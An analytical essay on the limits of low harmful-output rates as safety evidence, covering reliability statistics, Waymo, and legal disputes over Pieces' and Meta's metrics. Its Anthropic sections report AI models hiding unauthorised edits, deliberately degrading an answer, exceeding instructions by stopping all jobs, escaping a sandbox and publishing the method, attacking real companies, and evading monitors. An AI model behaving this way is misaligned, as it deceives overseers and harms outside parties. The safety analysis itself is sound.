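*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy". Angell and colleagues leave modeling what ordinary users ask to future work. Such a model would let them estimate how often rare failures occur in everyday use.

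## Does a low rate show that a system is safe?

At a billion messages a day, a harmful-output rate of one in ten million means 100 harmful answers a day. Few people would call the system unsafe if those answers were rude jokes, but most would if each one helped somebody plan a murder.

A company that offers a low rate as evidence of safety is arguing that harmful outputs were rare in the traffic it measured, so the system is safe. That only follows if four other things are also true:

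- The harms are about equally bad, and none is catastrophic.
- People will go on using the system much as they did when the company measured the rate.
- Failures are independent, so they don't all arrive together.
- Nobody is searching for the inputs that cause them.

These assumptions are reasonable for spelling mistakes in a chatbot's recipes. They are much weaker for the harms that worry people most.

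### Rare failures can do most of the damage

The expected harm from a system depends on three quantities:

expected harm = volume × rate × severity

The expected harm from a system depends on both its rate of harmful outputs and their severity, meaning the average damage from one harmful output. Suppose one chatbot insults a user once in 10,000 answers, and another gives dangerous medical advice once in ten million. If the bad advice does 10,000 times as much damage as an insult, the second chatbot causes ten times as much expected harm per answer, even though its rate is a thousand times lower.

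Weighting harmful outputs by severity requires a value judgment, because nobody can measure how many insults are as bad as one overdose. A company can avoid that judgment by publishing a separate rate for each level of severity.

Multiplying averages can also mislead, because failures may be more likely when the stakes are high. Suppose an AI agent takes a million actions a month, of which 100 could destroy important data, and it fails ten times, a rate of one in 100,000. If the failures are spread at random, the chance that any of them is among those 100 actions is only about 0.1%. But if the agent tends to fail when it is stuck on a hard task and has wide access, all ten could be among the 100, with the same overall failure rate.

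Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) considers the possibility that, if only a narrow set of situations triggers bad behaviour in its model Claude Mythos Preview, those situations are also the ones where that behaviour has the greatest effect. The company expects such coincidences to be "rare, but possible".

### Fewer failures, more risk

Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a small group of outside customers in April 2026. In internal testing, earlier versions had occasionally taken actions they seemed to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide them. Anthropic put the rate at under 0.001% of interactions. In one case, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then kept the edits out of the project's change history. In another, it came across the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method and reasoned that its own answer shouldn't be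 too accurate.

Anthropic also reported that its automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding tool. That limit is a tenth of the earlier one, but it covers only clear cases and is measured per transcript instead of per interaction. Anthropic warned that the rate could be higher in other kinds of use. It found no clear cover-ups committed by the final version.

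Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model "on essentially every dimension we can measure", but also judged that it probably posed a greater alignment-related risk than any model the company had released before. To explain how both could be true, Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on far more dangerous climbs. Staff gave Mythos Preview harder tasks and more access than earlier models, and supervised it less. If a new model fails half as often per task as the old one but does twice as many tasks, and each failure does three times the damage, the expected harm triples.

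Some of the failures were serious. When a researcher asked an earlier version to stop one evaluation job, it stopped every similar job at the company, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another time, a simulated user told the model to try to escape from a sandbox, a computer meant to be sealed off. The model escaped and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on public websites.

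Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

Even a count of serious incidents depends on what the monitoring treats as serious. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. Anthropic's monitors flagged both incidents, but a later filter did not pass them on to human reviewers, probably because it prioritised other kinds of risk.

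### Situations that nobody had tested

A rate describes past use, and a new kind of task can trigger behaviour that past use never did. Anthropic deliberately trained a model that put bugs into code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit missed the problem, though its monitoring caught it. Anthropic's staff did not use models in a way that would trigger the behaviour, so the model's rate of sabotage in their ordinary work would have been zero until somebody introduced a tool that used the same memory file across several sessions.

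The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 also began with an unusual situation. Its models were doing hacking exercises and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

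Anthropic's first search found three incidents, or one per 47,000 test runs. After discovering a fourth, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking, and found no others as bad. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. That rate is about 2,500 times lower than the first, even though the same companies had been attacked.

Neither rate predicts what the model would do if the situation came up again. When Anthropic recreated Mythos 5's situation in a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, but always after stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently on a real network.

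Tests before release had given no warning. Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, slightly worse than Mythos Preview's and better than that of all other earlier Claude models. No test had included both mixed signals about whether the environment was real and an exercise with no permitted solution.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. The exercises also ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. A low rate measured in ordinary conversations could therefore still be accurate for them.

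### One update reaches every user

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic (too eager to please). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

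OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update had done well in the company's automated tests and in a limited trial with users. *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update* recounts that some expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour "felt slightly off", but that the company gave their concerns too little weight.

If failures were independent, a service that averaged 100 harmful answers a day would almost never have more than 140 in a day. A bad update can push the count far higher because it changes the answers in millions of conversations at once. Suppose 0.01% of answers are normally harmful, and an update raises the rate to 1% for three days. The average for the year rises only to about 0.018%, but 45% of the year's harmful answers come in those three days.

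Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had already received five major updates since its launch. A rate measured before an update is only indirect evidence about the model people use afterwards.

A model and its safeguards can also fail for the same reason. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 answers and a monitor misses one failure in 100 when tested. Those rates can be multiplied to give a combined rate of one in a million only if the monitor is no more likely to miss the model's failures than the examples used to test it.

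*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the same problem in conventional software. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write several versions of a program so that if one version fails, another may still work. In experiments, this helped much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for every version.

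Anthropic found an example when it ran new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on the records of its break-ins. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them, too, to classify the environment as simulated. If a monitor misses half of a model's real failures instead of one in 100, the combined rate in the example above is one in 20,000, which is 50 times the one in a million obtained by multiplying the two rates.

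### When somebody is looking for the failure

A random sample of traffic reflects what people happen to ask. An attacker keeps looking for a request that produces harmful output, so the average failure rate can be almost irrelevant to whether the attacker succeeds.

The current version of one of Anthropic's internal monitors caught every one of a set of invented transcripts in which a model behaved dangerously. A staff member from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, then spent three weeks trying to get past the monitoring. But the monitor caught roughly 0% of attacks that used the best strategy a human came up with. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to find and use such weaknesses unless someone tells it about them, and it acknowledges that it relies significantly on keeping them secret.

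Feedback makes a search much more effective. In another test, Anthropic had Mythos Preview rewrite examples of cheating to get them past a monitor used during training. After a single rewrite, every kind of cheating still triggered enough flags to count as a severe issue, but with up to 50 edits and access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the kinds no longer did. Someone attacking a public chatbot doesn't normally see a monitor's reasoning, but can learn something from each refusal.

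An attacker who succeeds can also share the method. Suppose a chatbot gives one harmful answer per ten million messages, or 100 a day. If someone posts a prompt that reliably produces a harmful answer and 10,000 people try it the next day, the rate rises about a hundredfold, even though the model hasn't changed.

Agents can search for failures without anyone intending it, because an agent may try one workaround after another when something blocks its task. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in under 0.01% of Mythos Preview's outputs, most often when the model lacked the access it needed or a fault stopped it from finishing. In the hacking exercises that led to real break-ins, the models worked for 10 to 34 hours, which gave them plenty of time to search.

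### What a spotless record can prove

Engineers had to prove very low failure rates long before chatbots existed. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini asked how far a period without failures could justify the claim that software meets such a requirement.

They assumed that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no idea what it is. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another t hours without one is:

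t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting a billion more hours, it would first need to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing. To have a 95% chance of getting through a given period, it would first need to run without failing for 19 times as long.

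The same formula works with responses instead of hours. After a million harmless responses, there is an even chance that the next million will be harmless too. A service that gives 50 million responses a week produces a million in under three and a half hours. After a million harmless responses, its chance of going a whole week without a harmful one is about 2%.

An observer who already has good reason to expect a low rate can conclude more, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that reason. One such reason could be the developer's record with earlier products. If all n earlier products met the standard and nothing else is known, the next one has a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting it, or 90% after eight successes. This estimate assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones. Anthropic makes a similar argument from its earlier models, but gave it less weight for Mythos Preview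 because the jump in capability was larger than usual.

Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, which could make the system worse by any amount. A clean record from before the repair can't rule that out. The same concern applies to every retrained model.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving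 alone could not provide enough evidence.

Ten years later, one company is close to the smaller number. Waymo (2026) reports over 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. It estimates the difference at 47 crashes, which implies about three where human drivers would have had 50, a gap too large to plausibly be due to chance.

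The evidence about deaths alone is weaker, because even at the 2013 national rate human drivers would have had only two or three in that distance. Results for a single city can also be weak. Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2, but average drivers would have a 30% chance of the same result. Quartz (2026) also reports that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

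The same arithmetic applies to language models, and a popular chatbot gets enough messages in a day to test very low rates. But harmful answers are harder to identify than serious crashes, because both a classifier and the person who receives the answer can mistake it for a helpful one. Waymo can also compare its cars with human drivers on the same roads, but most of what a chatbot does has no such benchmark.

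Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, saw a similar shift in conventional software. Faster computers had made very long tests practical, so more of the doubt concerned the test oracle, the method for deciding whether each result is correct. For a chatbot, the oracle is usually a classifier or a human reviewer. Littlewood and Strigini also said that their earlier paper had not set one numerical limit for all software, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

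### What a low rate is good for

A measured rate is still much better evidence than a collection of anecdotes, because a random sample can show how common terrible answers are. A screenshot of a terrible answer, if it is real, proves that the system can produce one. But people share screenshots because they are strange or shocking, so even a hundred of them don't show whether such answers make up one in 1,000 or one in a billion.

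Rates are also useful for tracking changes over time, provided the company keeps its method and the mix of traffic fixed. If the classifier's recall stays the same, the confirmed rate doubles when the true rate doubles, so the company can detect the change without knowing the true rate.

A regularly measured rate is good for detecting when an update has made a system worse. Suppose staff check 5,000 answers a day for excessive flattery and normally find 50. If an update triples the rate, they will find about 150 the next day, far more than chance would explain. A check like this might have caught the April 2025 flattery problem early, but only if somebody had thought to measure flattery.

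Counting failures by type can also help developers decide which ones to work on. After seeing how Mythos Preview misbehaved in early internal use, Anthropic added training exercises that penalised the model for giving itself extra permissions or using destructive workarounds. Later versions behaved better, even in settings that the exercises did not imitate. Anthropic was also changing other parts of the training, so the exercises may not account for all of the improvement.

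For mild harms, a well-measured rate may be nearly all the evidence a company needs. A company can reasonably claim that its chatbot rarely swears at people if a large random sample of recent traffic contains very little swearing. If a single failure could kill many people, a low rate supports only the claim that such failures are rare in ordinary use.

### What else a safety case needs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* resembles one. It separates the chance that Mythos Preview would attempt something seriously harmful from the chance that an attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security. It then considers both for six specific dangers, such as the model copying itself out of the company's control or corrupting the training data of later models.

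This structure can include evidence that a harmful-output rate can't provide, such as what the model can do, what it can access and how often monitors catch planted attacks. It also opens the assumptions to criticism. For example, Anthropic argues that its monitoring would probably catch a model that attacked only rarely. Suppose the model has many good opportunities and attacks at each one with the same small probability. The chance of exactly one attack is highest when the model averages one attack, and even then it is only about 37%. So there is at least a 63% chance that the model either never attacks or attacks more than once, which would give the monitors another chance to catch it. The argument assumes that the decisions are roughly independent and that the company can undo the damage from the first attack, so it offers little reassurance about a single irreversible act.

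Some critics doubt that good behaviour is strong evidence that a system is safe. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares the model to a brilliant candidate in imperial China's civil service exams. Such a candidate would write excellent essays on Confucian ethics whether or not they believed them, because they would be able to predict what the examiner wants. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds that Anthropic trained away warning signs without understanding what caused them.

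A low rate can't settle this dispute, because a well-intentioned model and one that skillfully hides bad intentions could both produce it. Anthropic's response relies partly on Mythos Preview being bad at keeping secrets. In one test, the model completed a hidden task without detection about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length. Earlier models almost never went undetected, so this reassurance is likely to weaken as models improve. Zvi largely accepts Anthropic's view of Mythos Preview, but with less confidence.

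A company can also depend less on a very low failure rate. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote their 1993 paper, British nuclear industry guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety systems. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be a rule that it can't delete important data without human approval, or a test computer with no physical connection to the internet. Anthropic believes that none of its four break-ins would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

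## When have low rates been challenged as misleading, and what should be disclosed?

Publishing a low rate can get a company into legal trouble if officials think it misled customers. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, where a hallucination is an output that is false or misleading.

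### One severe error in 100,000

Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces also claimed a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001%, the same limit as 1 in 100,000. At least four major Texas hospitals used the product, and Pieces said it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries for its clients.

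Those two claims don't make clear what the errors were divided by. If the rate was per summary, there could have been up to 54 severe errors in 5.4 million summaries. If it was per statement, and each summary contained 20 statements (an invented number), there could have been up to 1,080, or one for every 5,000 summaries. Even if the rate was per summary, Pieces would have had to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error to support the claim with 95% confidence.

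The Texas attorney general alleged that the metrics were false, misleading or deceptive under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, the state also argued that Pieces had put the public interest at risk, because hospitals were using the software on real patients' data.

Pieces denied this, telling HIPAA Journal that it "believes strongly that it has accurately set forth its hallucination rate". Troutman Pepper (2024) notes that the settlement also records the denial. Pieces paid no financial penalty, and Holland & Knight (2024) report that the state gave up any claims based on the metrics. The case therefore didn't establish whether the rate was wrong or what the correct rate was.

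Pieces accepted duties that last five years, although the attorney general can end them after one year if the company asks. Whenever Pieces uses a metric to describe its AI's outputs in marketing, it must disclose what the metric means and the method used to calculate it. It also may not misrepresent its products' accuracy or its testing methods, and it must tell customers about known limitations that could hurt patients.

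Meeting these duties would answer the question about summaries and statements. They don't explicitly require a sample size or a confidence interval, though a full account of the method should include both. Alternatively, Pieces can skip the disclosures about a metric if an independent auditor's findings support its claims. An audit might produce a more trustworthy number, but a hospital could still not know what counts as "severe".

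### Meta's two measures of hate speech

A much larger dispute concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Reports* give the "prevalence" of several kinds of prohibited content, the share of content views that went to posts breaking its rules. No single law requires these reports, according to Kieran Maynard's *Meta — Community Standards Enforcement Report*, and Meta publishes them voluntarily.

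Social Media Today quotes Business Insider's account of a complaint against Meta on behalf of 33 states. Meta had reported that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 content views contained hate speech, or about 0.1%. But in its internal Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey, an average of 19.3% of Instagram users and 17.6% of Facebook users said they had witnessed hate speech or discrimination. The states argued that Meta's reports misrepresented how well it moderated its platforms, because they left out the survey data.

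The two sets of numbers are nearly 200 times apart, but both could be accurate because one is a share of views and the other is a share of people. If each view has an independent 0.105% chance of containing hate speech, a person who sees about 200 posts has a 19% chance of seeing it at least once. Someone who sees 200 posts a day would have a 77% chance within a week. The survey result is therefore not evidence that Meta's prevalence figure was too low.

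The survey also counted different things, because it covered discrimination as well as hate speech and respondents used their own judgment instead of Meta's rules. Judgment and rules can differ widely on other subjects too. In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* on suicide and self-injury, Meta explains that it removes posts that encourage self-harm but allows people to discuss it. A teenager might find a post about somebody's suicide attempt deeply upsetting and report it in a survey, even though it broke no rule. Survey respondents also forget some posts and misjudge others.

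The complaint is strongest as an objection to how Meta presented its figures. A parent who wants to know whether a child is likely to see hate speech needs the share of users who see it, and could easily mistake the 0.1% figure for that share. Meta also says that its reports give people "access to the same data we use to measure our progress internally". That claim is hard to reconcile with the reports' omission of an internal survey.

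Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures. The agreement ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and settled claims by 47 states, so no jury decided those states' claims.

### The same metric under looser rules

Meta relaxed its content rules in January 2025. It reported that in the following quarter its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by roughly half, while the prevalence of violating content stayed about the same in most areas. SMEX, a digital rights group, objected that the numbers looked better partly because Meta was "looking" for fewer violations.

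That is a fair explanation for the drop in mistakes, because a company that removes fewer posts will wrongly remove fewer too. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) confirms that it took action against less content in many areas. The explanation is less convincing for prevalence, because Meta has described estimating that figure by having reviewers check a sample of content views, which can include violations that its software missed.

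The looser rules are a bigger problem for the prevalence figure, because posts that Meta now allows no longer count as violations. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Harmful content surges on Meta platforms after policy rollbacks, report says* gives the example that the new guidelines let users call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. Suppose views of content that broke the old rules rose from 10 to 14 per 10,000 after the change, but the new rules allow 4 of those 14. The published prevalence would stay at 10 per 10,000, while users would see 40% more of what Meta used to prohibit.

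Meta could have shown the effect by having reviewers label one sample under both sets of rules. Without that comparison, campaigners have turned to surveys. In one from 2025, 66% of respondents said they had witnessed harmful content on Meta's platforms. The advocacy group GLAAD contrasted its own survey with Meta's figures, which it called "opaque to outside scrutiny". But neither a single survey taken after the rules changed nor an unchanged prevalence figure can show whether harm increased.

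### What part did prevalence play in New Mexico?

On 24 March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act and set a penalty of $375 million. LAist reports that jurors found Meta had made false or misleading statements and had unfairly taken advantage of children's inexperience. The court's documents don't show that the jury ruled against the prevalence metric.

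In a later ruling, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the judge described how the jury had to count violations. Jurors had to decide how many people under 18 in New Mexico used the platforms because they had not been properly informed of the alleged risks, or would have stayed away if they had been. They arrived at 75,000 and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each, a calculation that does not depend on whether the prevalence figures were right.

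Jurors heard about the metric. Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineering director, described the enforcement reports in his testimony, and Lee's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* lists the prevalence of content about teen suicide among the issues in the case. The metric may have influenced some jurors, but the trial also covered sexual exploitation, addictive design and Meta's other statements about safety, and the ruling doesn't attribute the verdict to any one of these.

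On 6 August, after a second trial without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance that had contributed substantially to a mental health crisis among young people. He also found that the enforcement reports were "insufficient to disclose" the risks to young users or to correct Meta's misrepresentations, though he did not find that the prevalence figures were false.

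Biedscheid gave two main reasons. The reports were hard to find, with no direct link from Meta's home page or the sign-up screen, and an expert witness, Nathaniel Lubin, had testified that they measure Meta's "own ability to detect problems" and not how often users encounter them. Lubin's description fits some other figures in the reports, such as the share of violations that Meta found before anyone complained. It fits prevalence less well if reviewers label a random sample of views. The ruling doesn't discuss that difference or mention Meta's user surveys. Molly Rose Foundation's *Appendix 1* shows that a planning document for one of those surveys, BEEF, had been in the court file since January 2024.

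Meta must pay $567 million into a fund for prevention and treatment, in addition to the jury's penalty. It must also show a banner to adults in New Mexico at least once a month and to users under 18 once a week. The banner links to its Transparency Center, where it publishes the reports. Biedscheid did not order Meta to publish survey results or change how it calculates prevalence.

He did order Meta to report a different rate to the state, its detection rate for new child sexual abuse material, and to improve that rate by at least 5% over five years. The ruling doesn't define the rate. If it means recall, the share of all such material that Meta detects, someone has to estimate how much Meta misses, which is difficult. The target is also ambiguous. A detection rate of 40% would have to reach 42% if the 5% is relative, or 45% if it means percentage points.

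ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) quotes Meta's response that it has "been transparent about the challenges" of removing harmful content. The company said it would appeal.

In October 2026, New Mexico won a separate $25 billion judgment over other statements. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) describes 26 deceptive statements, many by executives, made over more than 11 years on topics such as privacy, misinformation and hate speech. Meta argued that the state never showed that anyone in New Mexico saw or relied on the statements, and it plans to appeal this judgment too.

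### What disclosure laws require

Consumer protection law can punish a company for a misleading rate, but it doesn't normally require one. Newer laws on online platforms and AI don't require harmful-output rates either. Only the EU's Digital Services Act requires error rates for automated moderation:

| Law or code | Harmful-output rate | Error rate of automated moderation |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Not required | Required |
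| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Not required | Not required |
| California's SB 53 | Not required | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not required | Not required |

Under Article 15 of the Digital Services Act, online intermediaries that moderate content automatically, such as social networks, must publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their software at least once a year, with exceptions for small companies. Under Article 42, the largest platforms and search engines must report twice a year and give these indicators for each official EU language. The breakdown by language could show that a classifier works much worse in Maltese than in English.

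But the Act defines content moderation as action against material that users provide, so this duty doesn't clearly cover a chatbot's own answers. It also requires platforms to count what they removed, but not to estimate how much prohibited content people saw.

An error rate is useful only if readers know which error it measures. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in 11 or 12 was a mistake. These figures help people who worry about wrongful removals, but they don't show how many violations Meta missed.

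AI developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, the code asks companies to assess severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, monitor models after release, and report serious incidents. Most of the detail goes to regulators, and companies publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

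SB 53 and the RAISE Act also concentrate on catastrophic harm. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours. Even a complete list of these incidents wouldn't give the rate of ordinary harmful answers.

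SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. That could apply to a company that cites a tiny rate as proof that its model won't help anyone build a weapon. A misleading rate of bad answers about suicide would more likely fall under general consumer law, as the Pieces metrics did.

Companies therefore have an incentive not to publish a rate, because doing so carries legal risk and staying silent usually breaks no rule. Pieces, for example, can avoid the duty to explain its metrics if it stops advertising them.

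### Calls for the data, and reasons to withhold it

In a New York Times essay in October 2025, Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety work at OpenAI, criticized the company's new estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal planning. He objected that OpenAI hadn't compared them with earlier months, and wanted it to report such figures on a fixed schedule, perhaps every quarter, as some social media companies do. OpenAI's 2026 update gave no new percentages.

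Other companies, such as Pinterest, measure prevalence but keep the result private. A company may fear that competitors will quote its rate without context, or that a lawyer will cite it in a complaint. These fears are reasonable, especially when a rival with a weaker classifier can report a lower rate.

A rate can also change just because the company has improved its classifier. The company can run the old and new classifiers on the same sample and publish both results, so that readers can separate the change in measurement from the change in the product.

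Security is a better reason to withhold some details than to withhold everything. A list of phrasings a classifier misses would help attackers, but an overall rate, published with the sample size and the classifier's recall, would help them very little. A company could give the sensitive details to an independent auditor and publish the rest. The Texas settlement allows an auditor as a substitute for disclosure, but readers would be better off with both.

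### What to publish with a rate

A reader needs nine things to interpret a harmful-output rate: the definition of harm, the unit, the traffic covered, the period, the sample size, the classifier's errors, the confidence interval, the severity of the cases and an earlier figure obtained by the same method. Snap's 0.01% and Google's one in seven million came with only a few of them. All nine fit in a short table. The company and every number in this one are invented:

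| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Definition | A response that encourages suicide or self-harm, or explains a method |
| Unit | Responses |
| Traffic covered | 400 million responses in consumer chats, in all languages. Business use and temporary chats, about 15% of all responses, are excluded |
| Period | 1 to 28 March |
| Sample size | 2 million responses drawn at random. The classifier flagged 900, and clinicians confirmed 160 |
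| Classifier error | Recall of 80%, measured on 100 known harmful responses. Clinicians removed the false positives |
| Rate and interval | 0.010% after correcting for recall (95% interval: 0.008% to 0.012%) |
| Severity | 12 of the 160 explained a method. The other 148 were less serious |
| Earlier figure | 0.013% in February, with the same definition, sampling and classifier (208 confirmed in 2 million) |

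A reader can work out from this that users received about 40,000 harmful responses in four weeks. If the classifier detects both kinds equally well, about 3,000 of those responses explained a method.

The improvement since February is probably real. If the true rate hadn't changed, a gap as large as the one between 208 and 160 confirmed cases would occur only about 1% of the time. The February and March confidence intervals would overlap, but mostly because both include the same uncertainty about recall, which doesn't affect the comparison if recall stayed the same. A company that forecast its rate before release, as OpenAI has done, could add the forecast in another row.

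Recall is the least reliable figure in the table, because many of the 100 known cases probably came from user complaints and may have been unusually easy to recognise. If the true recall were 40%, the rate for March would be 0.02% instead of 0.01%, well outside the published interval. So the company should also disclose where its 100 test cases came from.
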